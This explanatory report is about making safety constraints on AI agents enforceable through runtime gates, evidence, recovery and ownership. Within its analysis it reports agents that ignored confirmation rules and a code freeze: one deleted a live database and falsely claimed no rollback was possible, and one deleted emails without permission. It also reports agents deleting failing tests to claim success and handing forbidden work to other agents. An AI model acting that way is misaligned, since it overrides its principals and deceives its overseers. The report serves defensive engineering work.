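# What makes a safety constraint enforceable: detection, evidence, recovery and ownership in safety-case practice

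## What are a safety constraint and a safety case, and what makes a constraint enforceable?

A safety constraint is a condition on a system's behaviour or state that must hold for the system to avoid a particular hazard. For example, aircraft in flight must keep a minimum distance from one another, a chemical plant must not release toxic substances, and a software agent with access to a bank account must not pay out more than an agreed sum. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters, and regulators of railways, aircraft and medical devices now often ask for a safety case before they let a system operate. Researchers and developers have recently begun to write safety cases for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose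 models.

A safety case usually depends on claims that certain constraints hold. But people can write down a constraint, agree on it and even test it without putting anything in place to make it hold once the system is running.

Consider an AI assistant that a small company uses to answer its correspondence and pay its bills. The assistant is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools: one sends email, another makes payments from the company's bank account. It works mostly unattended, under three rules:

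- It must pay no more than £1,000 to any recipient per day (the cap).
- It must send no personal data to unapproved recipients (the data rule).
- It must eventually obtain confirmation of every payment it makes (the confirmation rule).

### From hazards to constraints

The idea of a constraint used here comes from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts the analysis from losses, meaning anything the stakeholders cannot accept losing, such as lives, property, sensitive information or a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the hazard is the release.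 The analyst inverts the hazard to get a constraint. For example, "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft satisfy those standards. Each constraint refers back to its hazard, which refers back to the losses.

The assistant's rules follow this pattern. The cap addresses the hazard that one recipient, perhaps a fraudster or the holder of a mistyped account number, receives more in a day than the company can afford to lose. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) derives a constraint close to the data rule by inverting the hazard that an LLM agent transmits sensitive data to external entities. The confirmation rule guards against payments whose outcome is unknown. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong without any attacker, includes a case in which the user asks for a bill to be paid, the payment tool times out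 with the status unknown, and the agent carries on as though nothing had gone wrong. If the agent then pays again, the company may have paid twice.

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a pilot, a braking computer or a regulator, sends commands to a process, receives feedback about it and enforces constraints on its behaviour. On this view, an accident can happen even when no part is broken. For example, a software assistant can run exactly as designed and still email a payroll file to the wrong supplier.

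*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists constraints on the commands a controller must give under some condition, must not give, must give within a set number of seconds of an event, and must stop giving within a set number of seconds. The cap and the data rule are prohibitions. The confirmation rule requires an action but sets no time limit, which causes a problem discussed below. The *STPA Handbook* also includes a fallback form, "if the hazard occurs, then...". For example, if aircraft come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision.

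Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, proposes a wider definition that doesn't tie constraints to hazards. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he defines a safety constraint as a limitation that stakeholder requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. This includes legal and ethical limits, such as not shifting risk onto pedestrians in a poor district. A low overall accident rate could hide such a shift. Koopman's definition is reasonable for deciding what a safety case should cover, but the hazard-based definition is easier to use for enforcement because it requires someone to describe the state that the system must stay out of.

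### Claims, evidence and the diagram

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, divides a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support. Evidence consists of the test results, analyses, reviews and operating records that support it. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. Most arguments also need assumptions, which the safety case's writer asserts without support, and an operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which the claim applies. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that "System X is acceptably safe" is a weaker claim than one that names the operating concept. For the assistant, a usable claim might be that it keeps to the cap as long as all its payments go through one account and nobody else holds its bank credentials.

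Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a common way to draw such an argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Each claim is called a goal and sits in a rectangle. The top goal might be "The assistant pays no recipient more than £1,000 in a day". A parallelogram beneath it holds the strategy, or reasoning step, such as "argue over every route by which the assistant can move money". Solid-headed arrows lead down to a smaller goal for each route, and the chain ends in circles that point to items of evidence, such as a test report or a payment log. Hollow-headed arrows attach the background: a context box that defines who counts as one recipient, an oval marked A for an assumption, and an oval marked J for the author's reason for taking a step. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

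The SCSC standard states that none of this makes the argument true. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that a poor diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, because reviewers find it easier to check what is on the page than to notice what is missing. Its guidance also ranks the kinds of argument that can link evidence to a claim. Formal proof and repeatable measurement come first, followed by statistics, independent review and, last, indirect arguments, such as that competent staff followed a process.

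Koopman (2025) objects in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* that the usual definition of safety takes the environment as given. He asks who or what handles a departure from the specified operating environment. A human driver used to do this without anyone writing it down. Without the driver, the limits of the operating domain become constraints that something else has to enforce.

### Stating, testing, proving and enforcing

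People say that a system "has" a safety rule when they mean quite different things.

Stating a constraint means putting it where the people or model it applies to will read it, such as in a policy or in the system prompt, the standing instructions an LLM receives before it starts work. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that when rules were stated only in the prompt, specialised LLM agents violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks across three benchmarks. Better models reduce violations. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

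Newer models still break rules under pressure. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested an airline agent whose policy required an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. With cooperative customers, Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke the rule. When simulated customers answered the first request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking", it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and the older gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. Pressure can also come from the task. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents work they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. When the agents were also urged to persist, the violation rate rose from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one.

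Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. In the simulated economies of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), the model GLM-5 had a violation rate of 2.7% for explicit operating rules and 41.7% for privacy, so an assistant that respects the cap could still be careless about the data rule. An agent can also lose a rule partway through a task. Agents on long tasks condense their earlier context to save space, and *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes summaries that keep the objective but drop the prohibition. Given the same incomplete summary, one model asked for approval before suspending five user accounts, while another suspended them immediately. The agents' status messages did not show that a rule was missing.

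Testing means running the system on chosen cases and looking at what it does. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to confirm before acting and tried it on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On the real inbox it deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). A test can also measure the wrong thing. In Sikaroudi's first run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks, because the booking ended up in the expected state and the benchmark didn't check whether the user had consented.

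Proving a constraint in advance means showing, from a model of the system, that no run can violate it. Rushby writes the result as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S, the requirement R follows. This covers every run, which no amount of testing does, but only while the assumptions hold. On a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005, the unit that supplies air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. Its restart algorithm assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to what were essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

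Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give an example closer to the assistant. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, they modelled an agent that reschedules meetings and emails the participants. They worried that the agent would tell colleagues about a medical appointment when explaining why a meeting had moved. An automatic analyser searched the model's possible runs up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks when data flow was unrestricted and none when it was restricted, and the restrictions still allowed harmless rescheduling. The analysis covered only the model, so the result applies to a real agent only if something imposes those restrictions on it.

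Enforcing a constraint means acting on the running system so that the constraint holds. Sikaroudi's library, Concordat, withholds the tools that change bookings until the customer's latest message contains a yes. Agents using it made no unconfirmed changes, but Sikaroudi points out that this shows little because the gate and the measurement share one definition of "yes". A customer who wrote "yes, but not that one" would satisfy both. More usefully, agents completed about as many tasks with Concordat as without it (105 against 112 of 128 with Haiku, 22 against 20 of 50 with gpt-4.1, neither difference significant). Hong and colleagues also found that hard checks kept task completion about the same or improved it, possibly because a blocked agent gets clear feedback and tries a permitted route.

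### The four conditions

For a constraint to stay enforced, four conditions must hold besides the gate working when it is installed. They come from different traditions.

The first is timely detection, which is studied in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that builds monitors for running programs. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis et al., 2022) defines it as catching a hazardous state before it leads to an accident, while there is still time to act. Without it, the constraint fails because the harm is complete before anyone can respond. For example, if a report on Monday correctly shows that Friday's payments broke the cap, the money has already been paid.

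Auditing and safety-case practice both rely on recorded evidence. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a component that intercepts an agent's outgoing email, checks it against a data-handling policy, allows or blocks it, and produces a signed, timestamped record either way. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether the constraint held or was never checked.

The third condition, a defined recovery, comes from hazard analysis and fault-tolerant engineering. Without one, a visible violation keeps doing damage while people improvise a response. Yue saw the agent deleting the emails, could not stop it by phone, and had to run to the computer hosting it.

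Management and governance standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, require an accountable owner. When a constraint has no owner, nobody has both the duty and the authority to keep the check working as the system around it changes. STPA similarly assigns each controller responsibilities that refine the safety constraints, and the *STPA Handbook* lists feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it as a common design flaw.

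No single standard appears to list all four. The closest thing is a scheme from Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, which rewrites each rule as a tuple:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the payment cap, a is the acting party (the assistant), x is the type of action (a payment) and r is the resource it touches (the bank account). The condition φ is that the recipient's total for the day, including this payment, stays within £1,000. The decision δ is to allow, deny or escalate to a person, ε is the record of that decision, and o is the owner, such as the company's finance manager. Koch also asks whether the event is observable before it happens, which covers much of timely detection. The tuple doesn't include recovery, meaning what happens if £3,000 goes out anyway.

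Behavioural contracts for AI agents have the opposite gap, because they include recovery but no named owner. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes them as a combination of preconditions, invariants, governance policies and recovery. Their form of recovery is also disputed. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects that if a system relaxes its own thresholds after a violation, an attacker can move the limit by provoking violations. The four requirements of detection, evidence, recovery and ownership are therefore drawn from several fields. Each has long been used in practice, but the claim that they belong together has been tested much less.

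### Two preconditions

All of this requires a constraint precise enough to check, and many are too vague. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements: 61% gave no requirements at all, and 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The *STPA Handbook* also warns against the word, because describing a hazard as "unsafe flight" doesn't specify which condition is unsafe. Vague requirements can often be fixed. In the three benchmarks whose requirements they analysed in detail, Hong and colleagues judged 74% of the requirements enforceable by fixed checks, nearly all of which were simple and took few resources to run. *ContextCov* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, separates rules too vague to put into operation from clear rules that the agent breaks anyway,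 and a gate helps only with the clear ones.

Even the cap needs a more precise definition. If the assistant pays a supplier £600 at ten to midnight and £600 twenty minutes later, it breaks the rule over a rolling 24 hours but not by calendar day. If the supplier has two bank accounts, the company must also decide whether they count as one recipient. It settles on calendar days and counts all accounts in one name as one recipient, accepting that a recipient could receive up to £2,000 around midnight. The data rule takes more effort, because someone has to define personal data and keep the list of approved recipients. Doshi and colleagues do something similar for a requirement that emails leave out private information. They specify that all details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, that anything derived from private data is at least as private, and that every call to the email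 tool must exclude data private to the addressee.

Enforcement also requires something with the power to act on the system. Doshi and colleagues want that power in a component outside the agent that intercepts each tool call before it executes, so that the agent cannot bypass the check. The company can put a gate between the assistant and the company's bank because it controls the credentials, but it has no such power over an email that has already reached a stranger's inbox. Where the gate must sit depends on what it must detect and stop.

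The confirmation rule still fails the test of precision. If a payment is unconfirmed after an hour, or even a week, the bank has not broken the rule, because "eventually" sets no time limit. Rushby's remedy for such rules is to add a deadline.

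## Which constraints can be enforced at all, and where must the check sit?

A deadline makes violations of the confirmation rule detectable. If the company allows an hour, a payment that is still unconfirmed after 61 minutes has broken the rule. But a gate between the assistant and the bank still cannot enforce it, because the payment has already been sent and the gate cannot make a confirmation arrive. Even a precise rule may therefore be one that no gate can enforce. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules a gate can enforce.

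*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes three uses of a monitor, of which enforcement is the most demanding. In runtime verification, the monitor flags violations without changing the system. In runtime adaptation, it may let a violation happen and then change the system to limit the damage or avoid a repeat. In runtime enforcement, it sits between the system and the outside world and alters what gets through, so that the violation never happens.

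### Gates that can only halt a program

The theory starts with Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, who in 2000 studied components that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Schneider counts firewalls and most operating-system protections among them. Such a component sees only the run in front of it. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider derives three conditions that an enforceable rule must therefore meet:

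- The rule must classify each run on its own, without comparing it to other runs.
- If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation of it must break the rule too. The program might stop at any moment, so the gate cannot let a bad partial run continue in the hope that it will come good.
- Every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a safety property. Despite the name, the term has nothing to do with harm. It means that every violation happens at some definite step and that nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, let σ be a run, σ[..i] its first i steps and P the set of permitted runs. Then P is a safety property if

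σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

The cap qualifies because once the assistant has paid a recipient more than £1,000 in a day, nothing it does later makes that run acceptable. The data rule also qualifies, as long as it concerns what each email contains. A broader rule, that outsiders must learn nothing about the staff, would not. Whether an email reveals something depends on what the assistant would have sent if the facts had been different, and a gate can check only the actual run. Schneider notes that gates described as preventing information leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that implies there are no leaks. The labelling rule from Doshi and colleagues, under which anything derived from private data is at least as private, looks like an example. A stricter rule also stops harmless behaviour, and the strictest possible rule permits nothing.

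Schneider's mechanism is a state machine that runs alongside the program and checks each step before the program takes it. Suppose a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The machine has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The "file read" state has no transition for sending, so the machine halts the program if it tries to send. Several machines can run side by side to enforce all their rules, so the company can build its gates for the cap and the data rule separately.

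A constraint must be a safety property to be enforceable by halting the program, but that is not always enough. Consider a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected at a definite moment, but halting the program does not prevent it, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting prevents the violation.

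### Gates that can hold actions back

Most real gates can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model gates that can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. They call these "edit automata" and use "truncation automata" for gates that can only halt a program.

They judge both kinds by two standards. A gate is sound if whatever it lets through always obeys the rule. It is transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged, or replaces them only with equivalent ones. Soundness alone isn't enough, because a gate that blocks every payment enforces the cap but also stops legitimate payments. Transparency alone would permit a gate that allows every payment, including those that break the cap.

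An edit automaton gets its extra power from buffering. It withholds a series of actions, lets the program continue as if they had gone through, and releases them once the series turns out to be valid. Databases handle transactions similarly. Buffering lets an edit automaton enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that any session in which the program does something must eventually include an audit. Ligatti and colleagues call the larger class renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so during a valid infinite run the automaton repeatedly reaches points where it can release the actions it is holding.

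Buffering doesn't make the confirmation rule enforceable. The bank confirms only payments it has received, so a gate that holds a payment back until it is confirmed will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about email. A gate can't use the reply to a message to determine whether to send that message.

Another, less obvious difficulty would remain even if the bank cooperated. Ligatti and colleagues show that an edit automaton cannot enforce the rule "every resource that the program opens, it must eventually close" once there are two or more resources. The program can overlap them so that at least one is always open, and the gate then never reaches a point where the run so far is valid. Likewise, if the assistant always sends the next payment before the bank has confirmed the last, some payment is always outstanding, even if every payment is eventually confirmed.

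### Actions that a gate can see but not stop

Schneider's clock example is one case of a general problem. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides a system's actions into those that a gate can control and those that it can only observe. A gate can only observe clock ticks, and most gates can only observe administrative changes, such as giving a user a new role.

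A gate can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. It controls neither the failure nor the clock, but it does control the login, so it detects the failure, counts ticks and refuses logins until enough have passed. It cannot enforce a rule that the system must deliver within three time units of a request. Three ticks after the request, the gate has to let the run continue because the delivery may still come. If the next event is a fourth tick, the system has broken the rule, and the gate could not have prevented this because it does not control the clock.

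Basin and colleagues give exact conditions for this. A gate can enforce a rule if and only if every violation becomes irreparable at an action that the gate controls, a computer can decide whether any given finite history is the start of a permitted run, and the rule permits a system that has not yet done anything. If a finite-state machine can express the rule, a program can check in advance whether the rule is enforceable, although the check may require a great deal of computation for large rules. Basin and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can check this for rules expressed by machines with an added memory stack.

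The confirmation rule has the same structure as the delivery rule, so its one-hour deadline lets the company detect violations but not prevent them. To address the same hazard, a bill paid twice, the company can instead enforce a rule that the assistant must not pay a recipient while an earlier payment to that recipient is unconfirmed. Any violation of this rule happens at a payment, which the gate controls. The rule doesn't guarantee that a confirmation ever arrives, so a supplier may wait for money it is owed if the bank doesn't send one. Schneider describes a similar compromise for online sales: a gate can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

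### Gates in front of irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents, using the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money. A gate intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. The gate's decision depends on the actions that have already taken effect, which it cannot undo.

Ray's Theorem 1 states that such a gate can enforce a rule, soundly and transparently, if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories the rule permits. The gate must recognise them using only a finite set of states, a fixed number of memory slots, counters that it can keep separately for each recipient or other key, and answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this email contain personal data?". Something else answers these questions, and the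 theorem assumes the answers are correct.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and blocks any action that would take the history outside the permitted set. The gate is sound because a run can break a safety property only by taking a definite bad step, and the gate blocks every such step. It is transparent because a compliant run never contains one.

Conversely, no gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Some run breaks such a rule even though every finite beginning of that run is also the beginning of a permitted run. At each step, the gate cannot distinguish the bad run from a permitted one, so a transparent gate must allow the next action. It therefore allows the whole bad run, which makes it unsound. Ray shows that this holds even if the gate uses substitution or random choice.

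The assistant's three rules come out differently.

The cap needs one counter for each pair of recipient and day. When the assistant proposes a payment of v pounds to recipient k on day w, the gate checks whether

spent(k, w) + v ≤ 1,000

Suppose the assistant has paid a supplier £700 today and proposes another £400. The gate blocks the payment and leaves the counter at £700, so a later payment of £300 goes through. The gate must take the date from a clock the assistant cannot influence, because a false date would start a new counter. It must also treat all accounts in one name as a single recipient, as the company's definition requires.

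For the data rule, the gate can check exactly whether a recipient is on the approved list. Whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning, so in practice that check relies on a fallible judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier. The theorem still applies, but the gate then enforces "send nothing that the judge flags to an unapproved recipient", and any email that the judge wrongly passes goes out.

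The gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule, and Ray uses a rule of this form as the example of what such gates cannot enforce. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the assistant has broken the rule and the gate cannot recall the money. If the gate blocks the payment, it also interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come.

Two of Ray's assumptions limit where the theorem applies. The theorem assumes that a blocked action has no effect. That is reasonable for a payment, but a braking computer can violate a safety constraint by doing nothing. The theorem also does not account for how the agent responds to being blocked. When Ray reran 389 agent tasks that contained attacks, one gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only with the gate in place. A gate changes what the agent tries next, so an evaluation of the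 gate has to include the agent's reaction.

### The reference monitor

None of this helps if the assistant can bypass the gate. Computer security has a long-standing standard for this, the reference monitor, which *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) traces to Anderson and Lampson. It controls access to a protected resource and has three properties: the system invokes it on every access, nothing can tamper with it or bypass it, and it is small enough for people to check whether it is correct.

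The assistant's cap can meet this standard. The gate holds the only copy of the bank credentials, it keeps its counters where the assistant cannot write to them, and its check is a few lines of arithmetic. The cap would no longer meet the standard if somebody left a second copy of the credentials in a file the assistant can read. The standard is harder to meet for the data rule. Every email may pass through its gate, and the gate may be out of the assistant's reach, but the judge inside it is a language model, which nobody can analyse the way they can analyse an addition, so it doesn't meet the requirement of being small enough to verify.

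Besanson adapts the reference monitor to AI agents. SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. The first three are standard terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, and the framework adds constraints as something that a designer must specify separately. Every constraint has to declare five fields and an operating point. For the cap, these would be:

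- source: the company's finance policy
- class: hard
- predicate, meaning the condition that the gate evaluates: the recipient's total for the day, including this payment, is over £1,000
- verification point: before the payment
- response: block
- operating point, meaning how the check trades false alarms against misses: exact for this piece of arithmetic, but for the data rule's judge it would be the score above which an email counts as containing personal data

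Besanson calls a constraint that lacks any of SARC's required fields "a comment". These fields overlap with Koch's tuple, which also gives every rule an owner. SARC doesn't require an owner, although Besanson recommends that organisations record one for each predicate.

A constraint's class determines where its check belongs. The agent must never violate a hard constraint, so the check has to run at a pre-action gate or at an action-time monitor that can interrupt the action. A soft constraint can be violated at a stated penalty. For example, exceeding a spending target might slow the company's later purchases. The check for a soft constraint can run during the action or at a post-action auditor, which cannot undo the action but can affect the next one. An escalation constraint sends the decision to a person through an escalation router, and the action counts as denied if nobody answers in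 time. Besanson's rule of thumb is to use the strongest point at which the check is possible. If a gate can check a hard spending limit before a purchase, leaving the check to the auditor means detecting a violation only after the money is spent.

Besanson also advises against checks that make another call to a language model, because the call slows every step and brings back the unpredictability the check was meant to limit. Where a rule depends on meaning, Besanson would distil the judgement into a fixed classifier. That makes the data rule's judge faster and more consistent, but it can still be wrong.

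### Four layers, and a rule that lived in the weakest

A developer can put the check in any of four layers, which Besanson ranks from weakest to strongest:

- The prompt layer consists of instructions in natural language, such as "never pay anyone more than £1,000 a day".
- The orchestration layer is the program that runs the agent and dispatches its tool calls. A check here fails if the agent finds another route to the same effect.
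- The tool layer is the code of the tool itself. The agent cannot talk a payment tool out of refusing.
- The policy layer lies outside the agent's process altogether, for example in a network gateway, in access permissions or in a limit that the bank sets on the account.

Under SARC, no hard constraint may rest on the prompt layer alone. An incident in July 2025 shows why. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Lemkin's posts on X at the time, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, then wrongly told him that no rollback was possible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and said that this should never have been possible.

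The two men's accounts agree on the deletion but don't establish why the agent did it. Much of the news coverage repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but the model generated that text when Lemkin asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The cause matters less than the fact that the freeze existed only as words in a conversation, while the agent had access to the live database. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. In Besanson's terms, this moves the rule from the prompt layer to the tool or policy layer. An agent that can reach only a development copy can't change the customers' data, even if it ignores every instruction it receives.

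### Why a penalty is not a limit

A developer could also try to train the rule into the agent by penalising violations. Besanson gives a short calculation to show how this can fail. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. With probability 1 − ε the risky action earns a gain G, and with probability ε it causes a violation, which costs a penalty M. An agent that maximises its expected reward takes the risk when

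(1 − ε)G − εM > 0

which rearranges to

ε < G / (G + M)

Suppose the gain is £100 and the penalty is £999,900. The agent then takes the risky action whenever the chance of a violation is below 100/1,000,000, or one in 10,000. If the chance is one in 20,000, the action is worth £99.995 − £49.995 = £50 on average, so the agent takes it every time. Multiplying the penalty by about ten lowers the threshold to one in 100,000, but with any finite penalty the agent still accepts some risk. Very large penalties also make training numerically unstable. The alternative is to take violations out of the reward and set a separate bound on them. With the bound at zero, the agent may not take the risky action however large the gain.

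Besanson acknowledges that the argument applies only to rare violations whose probability nobody knows. If the developer knows ε, a large enough penalty works. The bound of zero also requires giving up the risky action and its gain entirely, because in the example the violation happens by chance after the agent has acted. The cap doesn't require this sacrifice, because whether a payment breaks it is already certain when the assistant proposes the payment. The gate can therefore stop exactly the payments that would break the cap and let the rest through.

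### What the SARC simulation can show

Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing agent. Each run had 1,000 orders with a median value of about €4,900. The agent's reward was the total amount it spent, chosen to push it against its limits. A hard constraint required approval for orders above €50,000. A soft constraint was supposed to slow further purchases once spending reached €475,000 in any 24 hours. An escalation constraint required a review of orders from first-time suppliers, about 13.5% of the total. Besanson compared five arrangements over 50 random seeds. "Policy-as-code" means a general-purpose engine that evaluates rules written as code.

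| Arrangement | Large orders placed without approval | Times over the soft spending limit | New suppliers without review | Assumed delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 ms |
| Filter on the agent's text output | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 7 ms |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 12 ms |
| Policy-as-code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 15 ms |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 21 ms |

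SARC, the workflow rules and the policy-as-code engine each allowed no hard violations. All three check the size of the order before placing it, and the simulated check never errs, so this result follows from the set-up. The most striking difference is that SARC had 89.5% fewer soft overages than policy-as-code. Besanson attributes this to a response in the SARC version that slowed purchases after the limit was passed. The policy-as-code version lacked that response, and Besanson expects that adding it would give a similar result. The table is best read as an illustration of what happens when a designer leaves a constraint without a response, and it tells us little about whether SARC is better than a well-configured alternative.

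Besanson also tested imperfect checks. When the predicate missed 10% of violations and the enforcement mechanism failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval. Simple multiplication gives about the same number: 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9. Besanson correctly concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the enforcement machinery. The further conclusion that they don't depend on how often the environment offers a chance to violate doesn't follow, because the multiplication includes both factors. A company with twice as many large orders would presumably see about twice as many go through without approval.

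A simulation with exact predicates can confirm that the parts fit together and reveal burdens such as the roughly 160 escalations per run that SARC sent to human reviewers. It cannot show how well people would write predicates for a real purchasing department. The simulation also did not include attacks, and an attacker would look for orders that the check misses.

### When several agents share the work

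Companies increasingly split work among several agents, and a constraint can get lost as it passes from one to another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. They define a constraint as being in force only while the agent has access to the rule when it acts, the rule is tied to the permission the agent is using, something can check the rule against what the action actually does, and an auditor can later work out what happened.

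They describe five ways this can fail, with examples from teams of coding agents. A summary changes "do not delete outside auth", where auth is a folder, to "clean up irrelevant files". An agent with permission to inspect a system hands the job to another agent, which treats that as permission to edit. An internal message that no filter checks contains a secret key. A log records a deletion but not who authorised it. An agent under pressure to report success deletes the test that was failing. In each case, every agent may appear to comply when examined alone.

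To measure leaks through internal messages, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems working on healthcare, finance, legal and corporate tasks. Sensitive information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents or shared memory in 68.8%. A filter on the final output cut output leaks to 2.9% of runs but left internal leaks at 68.8%. Also checking every message and memory write cut internal leaks to 4.6%. The replay shows which leaks a check could have caught, but not how the agents would have behaved once a check began removing information they would have used. The comparison between checking points is still convincing, because a filter on the output cannot affect a message that another agent has already read.

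The same data illustrate the value of transparency. A strict policy that removed everything sensitive eliminated the forbidden exposure, but it also removed all the information the final output was allowed to contain. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information, and 98.3% of its runs stayed within the researchers' limit.

Besanson describes a related failure called constraint laundering, in which an agent that is forbidden to do something calls a second agent that has no such rule, and the second agent does it. Under the proposed defence, the second agent inherits the first one's constraints and acts only with the authority that all agents in the chain share, so authority can shrink but not grow as work is passed along. If the second agent lacks the information to evaluate an inherited constraint, the check takes place at the last point in the chain where that information is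 available. Li and colleagues would go further and turn each rule into a cryptographically signed record, with a version, a scope and an expiry date, which the gate consults before every critical action, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's memory of the rule.

Inheriting a rule isn't enough to enforce the cap, however, because the cap depends on a running total. Suppose the company adds a second agent to handle refunds, with the same rule but its own count. Each agent can then pay the same recipient £1,000 on the same day without either gate detecting a breach. The agents need a shared counter, which in practice means both must pay through the same gate.

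### The gate enforces what somebody wrote

Critics of runtime gates can fairly object that a gate enforces the written predicate rather than the rule people had in mind. As Schneider pointed out in 2000, the machine that forbids sending after reading works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a program can send a message, and some of those ways may lie "deep within the bowels of the target". If the definition leaves one out, a program can use it to send a message even though the gate works as designed. Sikaroudi's gate, which would have accepted "yes, but not that one" as consent, has the same weakness. Under the cap, a fraudster who invoices under two names can collect £2,000 a day without the assistant breaking the rule as written. Besanson concedes that if a predicate misses a class of harmful actions, the resulting system is auditable "against the wrong specification".

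The theory does not solve this problem, because soundness and transparency are both defined relative to the predicate. The alternatives have the same problem, since a model told to "be careful with this data" must also interpret the instruction, and nobody can inspect that interpretation in advance. People can read a written predicate, argue about it and test it. Schneider suggests deriving its consequences and trying it out on scenarios, as with a prototype. Some of this can be automated. Ray shows that for a restricted rule language, which still covers caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access", a program can determine whether a rule could ever block anything. If the language is expressive enough, no program can do this for every rule, which is a reason to keep the language simple even when a richer one is available. Such tools cannot detect a rule that blocks the wrong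 things, so the company also needs someone who understands the hazard.

Li and colleagues answer the objection by narrowing their claim. They accept that many norms will never be expressible as predicates, and they ask for an operational form only for constraints that decide whether a critical action may go ahead. If an action's effects cannot be determined at the gate, they want the action held for repair, isolation or human review.

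Where the gate sits also affects how much the predicate has to cover. A gate inside the agent's program must cover every way the agent could move money, such as the payment tool, a script that calls the bank directly, or perhaps an email asking the bank to make a transfer. A gate on the bank account only has to cover one kind of event, money leaving the account, whatever route the request took. Moving the check closer to the protected resource therefore makes it harder to bypass and easier to specify, but leaves it with less context. The bank can add up payments to an account, but its records don't show that two account holders are the same supplier, or that the finance manager approved an exception this morning.

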